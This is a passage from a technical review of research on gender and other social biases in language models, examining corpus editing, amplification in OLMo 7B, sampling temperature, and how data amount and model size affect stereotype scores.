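Removing stereotypes about men raised the score for Black people by 3.3 points, and swapping the genders raised the score for white people by 2.4 points. Neither change obviously follows from the edit. Sentences about men include sentences about Black men, so removing them also changes the training text about Black people, but that alone is not enough to predict whether the score will rise or fall.

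A lower score for the targeted group is not always an improvement. When the researchers removed every mention of men from TinyBERT's training text, its score for men fell from 51.8 to 45.9, which is further from the neutral score of 50. When they removed every mention of women from GPT-2's training text, its score for women fell from 56.3 to 49.7. That is close to neutral, but a model trained on no text about women has no basis for preferring either answer, and it would be a poor model for writing about women.

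The swap gives another reason to be cautious about the scores. Swapping "he" and "she" throughout the text reverses its stereotypes without removing them. A model trained on the swapped text should prefer anti-stereotypical answers about as strongly as it used to prefer stereotypical ones, so GPT-2's score for women should have dropped from 56.3 to about 44. It dropped only to 52.9, and the score for men dropped from 57.0 to 55.4. The swap may have missed names and other clues to gender, or part of the StereoSet score may be unrelated to gender, for instance if the stereotyped answer is often the more common word.

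The evidence for side effects is weaker than Zheng and colleagues suggest. Many of the shifts are tiny. In one of their main examples, removing stereotypes about men increased the stereotype score for women only from 51.5 to 51.9. They used a single random seed and did no significance tests on the stereotype scores, although bias scores are known to vary between seeds. Some of the scores for Christians change in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests that one or two test items can produce a visible shift.

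The baseline is also a problem. Zheng and colleagues describe the unaltered TinyBERT in the table as the originally released model, so it may differ from the others in more than whether its training text was cleaned. It scored 46.7 on the religion items of CrowS-Pairs, while the six models trained without stereotypes about one group all scored between 60.0 and 62.9. Because the scores rose by similar amounts whichever group was chosen, the most likely cause is something the six models share, such as a new training run.

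The paper has no control like the one in the BabyLM study, where researchers removed an equal number of random sentences. Its description also contradicts its numbers in at least one place. It says that removing stereotypes about Christians made TinyBERT's stereotypes about men much stronger, but the reported score for men fell from 51.8 to 49.7.

Editing a corpus to help one group could still plausibly change how the model portrays others, so a developer would be wise to test for this. To establish that the edit caused a shift, researchers would have to train several models on the unaltered text with different random seeds and show that the shift is larger than the differences among those models.

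Zheng and colleagues also tried one larger model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which they trained further on Wikipedia without any sentences that mention women. The score for women fell from 70.7 to 66.3, while the scores for Black people and Christians each rose by 1.3 points. They compared this model with the original Llama 2, which had no extra training, so further training on Wikipedia could have caused the same shifts even with the sentences about women left in.

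## Do models reproduce the imbalance in their data or exaggerate it?

Women appear even less often in the output of OLMo 7B, an open model from 2024, than in its training text. The model also seems to exaggerate the differences between some kinds of work, though this is less certain.

Pretraining pushes a model toward copying the proportions in its corpus, so amplification needs an explanation. Imperfect learning can cause it, and so can the software that picks words from the model's probabilities. Amplification can also appear when researchers count people differently in the corpus and in the output.

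### Comparing Dolma with OLMo 7B

*How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares a model with its own training corpus, which was possible because the Allen Institute for AI had published both. The corpus, Dolma, has about three trillion tokens, and the model, OLMo 7B, was trained on 2.46 trillion of them.

The researchers searched Dolma for 220 occupations and sampled up to 100,000 documents for each. In these documents, they looked for sentences that mention both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "she", "him" or "husband". They counted a text as female if all its gendered words were female and as male if they were all male, and discarded texts with both kinds or neither.

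To get comparable output, they gave the base model 23 unfinished sentences about each occupation. Thirteen were neutral ("On a typical day, the plumber"), five were flattering and five were unflattering ("The negligent plumber fails at"). They collected 50 completions of each sentence under each of four sampling settings. One version of the paper reports over 16 million responses in total, but this design yields about one million per model, or three million for the three versions of OLMo 7B they tested.

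Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share of each occupation in the base model's output correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, whichever prompts and sampling settings the researchers used.

| Text | Average stereotype score | Average change in women's share from Dolma |
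|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT, after instruction tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct, after preference training as well | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

### Fewer women or stronger stereotypes?

The stereotype score is the distance between women's share of an occupation and 50%, averaged over all occupations. It runs from 0 to 0.5. Occupations that are 25% women and 75% women both score 0.25. Dolma and OLMo 7B Instruct can therefore have the same average even though one leans male and the other female.

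Thaler and colleagues call the last column of the table amplification:

amplification = average over occupations of (women's share in the output − women's share in Dolma)

The average change measures whether the model mentions more or fewer women, not whether it stereotypes more. If a model raised women's share of nurses from 75% to 85% and lowered their share of engineers from 10% to zero, both jobs would become more stereotyped, but the average change would be zero. A correlation can also fail to detect changes, since a model that halved women's share of every occupation would still correlate perfectly with its corpus. The strong correlation therefore shows that the model ranks occupations by women's share much as Dolma does, but it can't show how large the differences between occupations are in the model's output.

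A general shift toward men could account for most of the rise in the stereotype score from 0.25 to 0.35. If women are 25% of the people mentioned in an occupation, the odds that a person mentioned is a woman are 1 to 3. A model that halves those odds in every occupation makes them 1 to 6 in this one, and women's share falls to 14%. The score rises from 0.25 to 0.36, although the association between gender and occupation hasn't changed. Because Dolma leans male in most occupations, almost any general shift toward men will raise the average score.

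If nothing else had happened, the odds of a woman would have fallen by the same factor in every kind of work. The shares below allow a rough check. They follow from the paper's scores for groups of occupations and the direction in which each group leans.

| Kind of work | Women in Dolma | Women in base-model output | Change in the odds of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% | divided by 2.7 |
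| Construction | 13% | 7% | divided by 2.0 |
| Computing and mathematics | 18% | 13% | divided by 1.5 |
| Personal care | 58% | 52% | divided by 1.3 |
| Administrative support | 40% | 38% | divided by 1.1 |
| Cleaning and housekeeping | 52% | 54% | multiplied by 1.1 |

The odds of a woman fell much more in repair work than in office work, and rose slightly in cleaning. In Dolma, they are about 4 times as high in cleaning as in repair, but in the base model's output they are about 11 times as high. So the model seems to have both mentioned fewer women overall and separated some kinds of work more sharply. But it did not make every stereotype stronger, since personal care moved closer to an even split.

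These figures are rough because they come from scores rounded to two decimals and some groups contain very few occupations. Cleaning has four, and repair has six, including "restaurateur", which is presumably there by mistake.

A bigger problem is that the researchers' method miscounts gender more often in the corpus than in the model's output. "She took her car to the mechanic" counts as a female mention of a mechanic, and "The nurse's husband was late" counts as a male mention of a nurse because "husband" is on the list of male words, although neither "she" nor "husband" refers to the worker. Such errors make occupations in Dolma look more alike in gender balance than they are. They are less common in the output because when the model continues "When working, the mechanic", the next pronoun usually refers to the mechanic. Some of the apparent increase in stereotyping could come from this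 difference.

Dolma's 23% for repair work is also an average over news stories, novels, advertisements and other text. Women may be rarer in sentences that resemble the prompts, and a model that reproduced their share in those sentences would then appear to exaggerate the imbalance in the corpus. Researchers could test this by finding sentences in Dolma that begin like the prompts and counting the women and men in them.

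The two tuned versions mention women more often than Dolma does. In the output of OLMo 7B Instruct, women are the majority in most occupations. The increases were still smallest for manual jobs, so the output kept much of the pattern by occupation, but its correlation with Dolma dropped from strong to moderate. The researchers gave these two versions questions and instructions, such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber", instead of unfinished sentences. The change from the base model therefore combines the effects of tuning and of a different kind of prompt. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* reports a shift in the same direction for the newer OLMo 3, where the odds of a female persona rose at every stage of post-training.

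### How choosing words can exaggerate a lean

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and separate software uses these probabilities to choose one. If the software draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, a model that gives "she" a 75% probability will write "she" about 75% of the time. If the software always chooses the most likely word, the model will write "she" every time, which exaggerates the imbalance without any further learning.

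A setting called temperature produces intermediate results. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two pronouns, this means:

new odds = old odds ^ (1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, the odds of "she" for a nurse rise from 3 to 1 to 4.8 to 1, which raises the share of "she" from 75% to 83%. In the invented corpus from earlier, where 10% of engineers are women, the share of "she" for engineers falls from 10% to 4%. The odds of "she" for nurses therefore go from 27 times the odds for engineers to 111 times. A low temperature strengthens both the association between job and pronoun and any overall lean toward one pronoun, even if the model has learned the corpus perfectly.

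Thaler and colleagues tried plain sampling, a temperature of 0.7, and two methods that discard unlikely words, top-k and top-p sampling. Top-k sampling kept only the 40 most likely words. These will usually include both pronouns, in which case the odds between them don't change. Top-p sampling kept the most likely words until their probabilities added up to 90%. If the only candidates were the two pronouns, "he" would reach 90% by itself for an engineer, and the model could never write "she". In real text, other words could also fill the same position, so this would happen less often.

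The sampling setting and the type of prompt had little effect on women's share. Together they explained 2.2% of its variation for the base model, 2.7% for the SFT version and 0.7% for the Instruct version. Thaler and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version of their paper that the model amplifies the imbalance regardless of the sampling settings and type of prompt.

This test could easily miss the expected effect of temperature. A lower temperature should raise women's share in occupations where it is above half and reduce it where it is below half, so the changes partly cancel out when the share itself is analysed. Occupations also differ so much that almost any other factor will explain only a small part of the variation. Analysing how far each share lies from 50% would have been more informative.

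Even so, the sampling settings are unlikely to explain most of the rise in the stereotype score from 0.25 to 0.35. If plain sampling produces women 25% of the time for an occupation, a temperature of 0.7 would lower that to about 17% and raise the occupation's score from 0.25 to 0.33. But only one of the four settings used that temperature, so it would add about 0.02 to the average. The two methods that discard unlikely words might add a little more.

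### Preferences in sentences without gendered words

The OLMo study shows that the model's output follows the corpus quite closely across occupations. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (2024), Belem, Seshadri and colleagues tested models on sentences that give no hint of a job or a stereotype, such as "We appreciate that he's here". Of 28 models, 22 preferred this sentence to the same one with "she", a result that is harder to explain by the training text.

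Their method, UnStereoEval, first counts which words occur within ten words of "she" and "he" in the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models. It then scores each word's association with "she", using the same formula as for the nurses and engineers earlier. The researchers picked 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write sentences around them, using at most 5, 10 or 20 words. They then swapped the pronoun to make pairs, had ChatGPT remove unnatural sentences, and dropped any pair that contained a word with a strong association. They filtered WinoBias and Winogender in the same way. Six computer scientists checked samples of the new sentences and judged about 97% of them neutral.

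A model passes the test on a pair of sentences if it gives neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. On the shortest sentences, the 28 models passed on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. Belem and colleagues had expected a model that learned the Pile's distribution to show no preference, so they suggest the preferences may not result simply from the training data.

That expectation doesn't account for base-rate skew. A word score of zero means that the odds of "she" near the word are the same as in the whole corpus, which may not be even. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the corpus, a model that copies it perfectly should give "he" twice the probability in a neutral sentence. That ratio exceeds the limit of 1.65, so the model would fail on every pair. The researchers' filter removes associations but not the overall imbalance between "he" and "she".

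This explains the results on the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences well, but not the results on the new sentences. Every model the researchers tested leaned male on the first two sets, usually by a wide margin. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model leaned toward "she" minus the percentage on which it leaned toward "he".

| Model | New sentences, up to 5 words | New sentences, up to 20 words | Filtered WinoBias |
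|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | +58 | +37 | −72 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | +47 | −72 |
| Pythia 12B | +21 | +30 | −55 |
| Llama 2 70B | −27 | +7 | −65 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −3 | −63 |

OLMo 7B leans strongly toward "she" in one set of sentences and strongly toward "he" in another, so a single overall lean toward one pronoun can't explain both results.

The position of the pronoun may be part of the explanation. In the short new sentences, the pronoun is usually the first word, while in WinoBias it typically comes after about nine others. When a sentence opens with a pronoun, the model has no earlier words to use, so its preference between "She" and "He" as a first word affects its score on every such sentence. That preference could tilt thousands of pairs in the same direction. To test this, researchers could subtract it from each score, much as Kurita and colleagues subtracted a baseline.

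Such a quirk need not come from the word associations in the text. Each Pythia model has a second version trained on a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents. For the model with 12 billion parameters, removing duplicates increased the lean toward "she" on the shortest sentences from 21 to 49 points. Across the Pythia models, the effect on the share of pairs passed ranged from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of 17. Removing duplicates seems unlikely to change the gender associations of common words by that much. Since other bias scores also vary between training runs, some of these differences may have little to do with gender in the text.

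Word counts can also miss associations. The filter uses only the score of the most strongly gendered word in a sentence, and its stricter setting allows scores up to 0.65. If the scores use natural logarithms, a word at that limit can nearly double the odds of a pronoun, which is enough to fail the test. Several weaker words associated with the same gender could together have a similar effect. Word counts can also miss associations that depend on a phrase. For example, "painted" and "nails" might each appear about equally often near "he" and "she", while "painted nails" appears mostly near "she".

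The filter let some first names through. "Brad is known for his creativity" passed a stricter limit than the ones used in the main tests, and only ChatGPT's separate check removed it. The counts of "he" are also somewhat noisy because the Pile includes Spanish text, where "he" is a form of the verb "to have". The choice of gendered words affects the result too. Ranking words by how often they occur near "wife" and "husband" partly reverses the ranking based on several other pairs, probably because people often mention wives when writing about men.

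*Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) tests whether verbs and objects, as well as occupations, carry associations with gender in sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him". Replacing the occupation with "someone" made the bias smaller and changed its direction, so the rest of a sentence can be associated with a different gender from the occupation.

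Gendered words seem to contribute to the preference, although most of it remains when they are removed. On Winogender, tightening the filter removed more than half of the sentences, and most models did better, one by almost 12 points. Belem and colleagues argue that gendered words are not the cause, citing the shortest sentences, where the stricter filter changed pass rates by less than 1.4 points. But those sentences had few gendered words to begin with, and the filter removed only 16% of the sentences, so a large change was unlikely.

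UnStereoEval shows that associations between single words and pronouns are not enough to predict a model's gender preference in a given sentence. This does not refute the idea that models get these preferences from text. Nearly half of the models tested, including OLMo 7B, were trained partly or wholly on text outside the Pile, so the word scores only approximate the associations in their training data.

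A more direct way to test for amplification is to add a known amount of biased text to a corpus and measure the bias in models trained on it. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) does this with simple n-gram models and transformers. Different kinds of model responded differently to the same added bias, and some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately. The results for n-gram models depended heavily on how many previous words the model could use, while transformers were less sensitive to their design. So sampling or careless counting does not always explain amplification, and the amount of amplification varies with the model and the type of bias.

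### Diseases and demographic groups

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison beyond gender and jobs to disease. They compared how often a pretraining corpus mentions diseases together with different demographic groups, how models associate those diseases and groups, and how common the diseases are in each group in the United States. The models' associations differed substantially from the real rates.

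With all three figures, researchers can separate the errors a model learned from its corpus from the errors it added. Suppose 30% of people with a disease belong to a certain group, but 60% of the corpus's mentions of patients with the disease are about that group, perhaps because doctors and journalists write more about it when they discuss health inequality. If a model puts the share at 65%, it is 35 points above the real figure, but only 5 of those points were added by the model. A study that compared the model only with its corpus would find almost no amplification, and one that compared it only with medical statistics could not tell that most of the error came from the text.

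## Does training on more text, or with a larger model, reduce stereotypes?

Training on more text of the same kind does not seem to reduce a model's gender skew. Larger models often favour the stereotype more strongly than smaller ones when a sentence gives no clue about gender. But they are also better at using clues about gender, so they make fewer mistakes when the text makes a person's gender clear.

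"Scale" can mean the amount of distinct text, the number of parameters, or the length of training, measured by the total text processed, including repeats. A model trained on one billion words ten times processes as much text as a model trained on ten billion words once, but only a tenth of that text is distinct. Developers usually increase all three together, so comparing an old model with a new one cannot show which of them mattered.

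### Why more of the same text should not help

Suppose that women are 10% of the people whom a certain kind of text mentions in some occupation. If a corpus contains n of these mentions, the share of women in it will typically differ from 10% by about:

standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 / n)

The error in estimating a 10% share is 3 percentage points with 100 mentions, 0.3 points with 10,000 and 0.03 points with a million. More text therefore gives a more precise estimate of the same skew. Pretraining pushes a model toward the shares in its corpus, so a model trained on the largest corpus should settle most reliably on 10%.

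More text could reduce over-generalisation. If each mention of an occupation has a 10% chance of referring to a woman, there is a 35% chance that 10 mentions include no women, and the model would have no direct evidence that women do the job. With 100 mentions, that chance is about 1 in 38,000. A larger corpus is also more likely to show women in varied situations, even if their share of the mentions stays the same.

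Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a larger crawl of the web does not guarantee more diverse text. Some people have little access to the internet, and others leave sites where users harass them. Developers then choose which sites to crawl and which pages to filter out. A larger crawl that uses the same sources and filters will leave out the same people.

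Developers can also grow a corpus by adding different sources. Suppose 400 documents in a corpus contain "he" and 100 contain "she", roughly the ratio on Hacker News. Adding novels in which 250 documents contain each pronoun lowers the ratio from 4:1 to about 1.9:1. The improvement comes from the new mix, so replacing half of the old text with novels would have achieved it without growing the corpus. Whether the associations with particular jobs also weaken depends on what the women in the novels do.

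Weak evidence suggests that training on text from broader sources reduces stereotypes. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala, 2023) compared 39 existing masked-word models and found that multilingual models tended to have less biased scores than English-only ones. This may be because text from more countries contains fewer American stereotypes. But the tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, are in English, and a model that is worse at English would also score closer to the neutral 50.

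### Experiments on the amount of data

The cleanest experiment on the amount of training data was done with models that match images with text. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion pairs of web images and captions for *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, then drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. They trained models of three sizes on each set and compared them after the same length of training, so at each size only the amount of distinct data differed. A model given the smallest set was trained on each pair about 100 times, while one given the full set was trained on each pair once.

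They took random pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and checked whether the model matched each one more closely with "Male" or "Female". Most ImageNet pictures show objects or animals, so this tests base-rate skew, a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the picture shows. The table shows how often the models matched a picture more closely with "Male".

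| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Middle | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Largest | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Training on a hundred times more data left the lean at about 85%. It rose slightly in one model, fell slightly in another and moved both ways in the third, so these changes are probably noise.

The researchers also tested whether the models associated occupations with gender. They showed the models photographs of women and men and had them choose between two labels, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not reduce the association, although a test with five pairs of labels could miss a small change.

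The extra data did help with things that are rare on the web. In a test of guessing where photographs of household items came from, the middle-sized model's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when it trained on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion. Image search in less common languages such as Telugu also improved. These gains are expected from the sampling argument, since a larger random sample contains more examples of everything rare but keeps the same proportions.

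Wang and colleagues also conclude that more data made the models' accuracy more equal across groups. Their results support this better for regions of the world than for income. As the training data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, the gap between regions narrowed slightly at all three model sizes, but the gap between richer and poorer households narrowed clearly only in the smallest model, from 32.5 to 29.0.

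Models trained on a larger version of LAION, a public collection of images and captions, have shown more bias, but the amount of data may not be the only cause. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a study in which models' gender skew doubled and their racial skew increased when the training data grew from 400 million image-caption pairs to 2 billion. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found more hateful content in the larger version's captions, so the mix of content had changed along with the size. The models trained on the larger version may also have trained for longer.

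*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* compares models of equal size, each trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Models trained on LAION data showed more gender bias but less racial bias than models trained on a private OpenAI collection. The paper concludes that the composition of the data mattered more than the size of the dataset or the model.

Research on language models has mostly treated the amount of training text as a side issue. *When More Data Is Not Enough*, an unsigned 2026 abstract on a George Washington University website, describes further training of BERT on English text from the 1910s to the 2010s. One series of runs started with text from the 1950s and added one decade at a time. The models' associations did not match a 1950s survey of attitudes to gender any better as the text grew, and the abstract reports no linear relation between the amount of text and the improvement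 in fit.

This is weak evidence about whether more text reduces stereotypes. A model that matched a 1950s survey perfectly would be highly stereotyped, so a better fit does not mean less bias. There is also no reason to expect text from the 1990s to improve the match with attitudes from the 1950s. The abstract gives no figures, and without an author or a full paper, nobody can check the method.

The models' fit with data on the gender make-up of occupations followed nearly the same pattern whether the data came from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s. The abstract suggests that text reflects a long-lasting division of work between women and men more than short-term changes in who is employed. If so, adding recent text to a corpus might change a model's associations less than one would hope.

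### Larger models make fewer errors, but more of them fit the stereotype

A model with more parameters can fit its corpus more closely, which could make it look more biased on one test and less biased on another. If a sentence gives no clue about a person's gender, the larger model's association between gender and job should be closer to the one in the corpus. The larger model should also be better at using a clue when the sentence includes one.

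Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, found that larger models made fewer errors but showed more stereotyping. They compared models of different sizes within three families: RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5. For RoBERTa and T5, they used sentences that give no clue to the person's gender, such as "___ worked as a nurse". They measured how strongly each model associated an occupation with a gender, relative to a baseline, as Kurita and colleagues did. The score was positive if the association matched the majority gender in US labour statistics. The average score rose with model size in both families.

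They then tested all three families on Winogender, where the sentence determines whom the pronoun refers to. Larger models were more accurate. They were also less biased, as measured by how often their answers changed when only the pronoun's gender did.

Tal and colleagues next looked at the remaining errors. They called an error stereotypical if the model got the sentence wrong when the pronoun went against the stereotype but right when the pronoun matched it. The table shows stereotypical errors and errors in the opposite direction, each as a share of all the model's errors.

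| Model | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, smallest | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa, largest | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 21% | 1% |
| T5, smallest | 9% | 7% |
| T5, largest | 16% | 1% |

A larger model can produce fewer stereotypical errors even if a larger share of its errors are stereotypical, because it makes fewer errors overall. For example, if a small model made 200 errors and 17% were stereotypical, that would be 34 stereotypical errors. If a large model made 60 errors and 41% were stereotypical, that would be about 25.

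Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way. A more cautious reading is that larger models stop making errors caused by misunderstanding the sentence, so the remaining errors are those where the stereotype suggests the wrong person. Their results on sentences with no clue to the answer are better evidence that the association itself grows stronger.

In *Pythia*, model size had opposite effects on CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, which fits this pattern because only WinoBias has right answers. Japanese models with more parameters answered more questions correctly on a Japanese version of BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people, but they also had higher bias scores (*Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, 2025).

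### The effect of size depends on the corpus

If larger models learn their corpus better, the effect of size should depend on what the corpus contains. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, tested this by training BERT models of four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters. They trained each size on English Wikipedia, on an English part of Common Crawl, and on a mixture of the two. All the models trained for 8,000 steps, and models trained on the same corpus saw the same text in the same order.

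Researchers measured the association between pronouns and 28 occupations. On Wikipedia, it grew slightly with model size. On Common Crawl, it seemed to shrink, and on the mixture it showed no consistent trend.

The researchers suggest that Wikipedia contains stronger gender stereotypes than Common Crawl. They compared how often pronouns occur with occupations in each corpus, and "professor" occurred with "he" significantly more often in Wikipedia. But only five of the 20 comparisons they list were significant, and not all of those showed stronger stereotypes in Wikipedia. "Nurse" occurred with "she" more often in Common Crawl. A difference between the corpora would also be a better explanation for why one model is more biased than another than for why bias falls as models grow. The differences in trend are small, and bias scores vary between training runs, so some of these differences could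 be due to chance.

Results for other groups were clearer. The researchers had the models complete sentences about some 50 groups, such as "Muslim people are ___", and measured how negative the completions were. Larger models produced more negative completions whichever corpus they were trained on, and models trained on Common Crawl produced the most. The text in Common Crawl was itself more negative than Wikipedia's about nearly all of these groups.

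In this test, completions from models trained on Common Crawl also became more negative as training went on, except in the smallest model, while completions from models trained on Wikipedia stayed about the same. Longer training seems to strengthen a bias when the corpus contains it, at least in models that have not trained for long. These models trained for only 8,000 steps, and the gap that Patel and colleagues found in a larger Pythia model opened only after 80,000.

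Ali and colleagues also trained their models to recognise toxic comments and counted how often the models flagged harmless sentences that mention a group. The larger models made fewer of these mistakes, and the differences between groups shrank, whichever corpus the models had learned from. Even the largest flagged harmless sentences containing "gay", "queer" or "homosexual" unusually often.

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, found the opposite trend in another practical task. They trained seven BERT-type models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then compared the models' ratings of two versions of each review, one with all the gendered words made male and one with them made female. With their longest list of gendered words, the average difference rose from 0.0056 in the smaller BERT to 0.0082 in the larger one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also rose with size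 in RoBERTa and ALBERT.

These differences are tiny, and the number of parameters doesn't explain how they vary between model families. The larger ALBERT has 17 million parameters, but its difference of 0.0172 was twice that of the larger BERT, which has 340 million. The two studies also measured different things. Ali and colleagues counted wrong answers, which become rarer as models improve, while Jentzsch and Turan counted any change in the rating, even when the model still classified the review correctly.

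### Prejudice about dialect

A model can also react to a group that the text never names. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writer was like. In one part of the study, the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and a version beginning "I am so happy". The researchers compared the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" after each text. They call a difference covert prejudice, because the text never mentions race. To measure overt prejudice, they asked the models about African Americans directly.

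GPT-4 associated African Americans most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but it associated African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The dialect also affected which jobs the models matched with a writer. They associated speakers of African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least strongly with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the other defendants.

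Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. A plausible explanation is that a model has to recognise a dialect before it can associate the dialect with what other people write about its speakers, and small models recognise it less well.

The study tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 models in several sizes, and within each family the sizes shared the same training data. Size is therefore a more likely cause of the trend than it would be if the models were unrelated. However, the study grouped models from different families into size classes to produce the published trend, so differences between families may contribute to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also trained on human feedback, which could itself reduce overt prejudice.

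### Newer models give mixed results

Recent studies mostly test assistants, where the effect of size is harder to isolate because developers may have tuned the small and large versions differently. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result also depends on whether a model has to choose between people. For example, researchers might ask in separate prompts whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher and whether it should hire James, or they might ask which of the two it should hire.

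One study compared the strength of gender preference with the number of parameters in 12 models. When the models had to choose between options, larger models tended to have stronger preferences, with statistically significant correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 on three of five benchmarks. When the models judged each option separately, the correlation was significant on only one benchmark.

The results of Marcuzzi and colleagues show that larger models have stronger preferences when they compare people, but not always that they have stronger stereotypes. They conclude that larger models are more biased, but their measure ignores the direction of the preference. The correlation of 0.82 comes from a benchmark about who should receive something desirable, where the models mostly favoured women. The other two significant correlations come from StereoSet and RedditBias, where the models rated associations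 that go against a stereotype as more unusual. A model could do this simply because it has learned which associations are common.

The prompts also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Without that instruction, the preferences were much weaker. On RedditBias, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.22 instead of 0.75, where 0 means no preference.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) describes people through characteristics typical of their group instead of naming the group. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest bias score of the open models, at 0.39, while the much smaller Mistral 7B and Phi-4-mini scored 0.23 and 0.28. These models come from different companies, so their training data and tuning could explain the difference as easily as their size.

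*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026), a study of French health records, suggests the opposite. The researchers reduced 958 patients' notes to facts such as occupation, marital status and smoking. They removed the grammatical signs of gender, for example by writing both the male and female French words for "nurse". Nine models then predicted each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male).

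The smaller models generally made more confident guesses. The bias score measures how far the guesses lie from 4, which means "uncertain". A model that always answered "uncertain" would score 0, and one that was always certain would score 3. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65, and both leaned male. Most differences between models in the same family were small. The exception was Mistral, whose two models also differ in vocabulary and possibly in training data.

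These results may be consistent with the finding that associations grow stronger with size. The larger models may have the same associations but answer "uncertain" more often, an option that a forced choice between "he" and "she" does not offer. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added the answer "prefer not to answer" to BBQ, the ten models in their main analysis picked it at least 80% of the time. Ngo and colleagues found that the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 both tended to avoid guessing, but relied on different facts when they did guess.

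Not all older models follow the upward trend either. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 39 masked-word models, those with more than 100 million parameters tended to be less biased than smaller ones. But the researchers did not train any of the models, so the larger ones may also have had different training text or methods.

### When text and model size grow together

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama base models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 15 trillion tokens. They report that as model size and the amount of training text grew, explicit stereotyping fell but implicit stereotyping rose.

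In the implicit test, a model receives five men's names, five women's names, and two attributes such as "career" and "family". It has to match one name with each attribute, and the answer counts as stereotyped only if both matches fit the stereotype. In the explicit test, the model receives a statement of the same stereotype and rates its agreement. On a scale where 1 means that every answer was stereotyped, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 0.72 on the implicit test and 0.03 on the explicit one.

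Part of the rise in the implicit score could come from larger models being better at the task. A model that picked two of the ten names at random would score 0.28, and an unbiased model that correctly picked one name from each group would score 0.50. The largest model scored 0.72, above both, so it does show stereotyping, but a small model with a low score is not necessarily less biased. The explicit scores have a similar problem, because small base models may agree with a statement more or less arbitrarily.

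The study also can't separate the effect of more text from the effects of other changes between Llama generations. Meta trained all three Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, but it also changed which text it used. Token counts include any repeated text, so they measure the length of training rather than the amount of distinct text.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found significant explicit bias in all 12 of its tests of GPT-3 but in only one of 12 for GPT-4o, while implicit bias increased. These changes may not be due to scale alone, because OpenAI also changed its training methods between the two models. Post-training probably explains much of the fall in explicit bias.

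### How well supported is the claim about data?

There is good evidence that bias does not shrink as the training data grows, as long as the new data has the same composition as the old. The sampling argument predicts this, and the experiment with 100 billion image–text pairs confirms it for a lean toward men and, more tentatively, for associations with work. It is reasonable to apply the result to language models, since they also learn the proportions in their data, but the direct evidence comes from images and captions.

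More data can help, because new sources can change the proportions in the data and extra examples improve a model's grasp of rare languages and places. Extra examples may also teach a model more about women in jobs where the text seldom mentions them, but none of these experiments tested this. The claim that more data makes models more biased rests mainly on LAION and on successive generations of commercial models, where the composition of the data changed as well as the amount.

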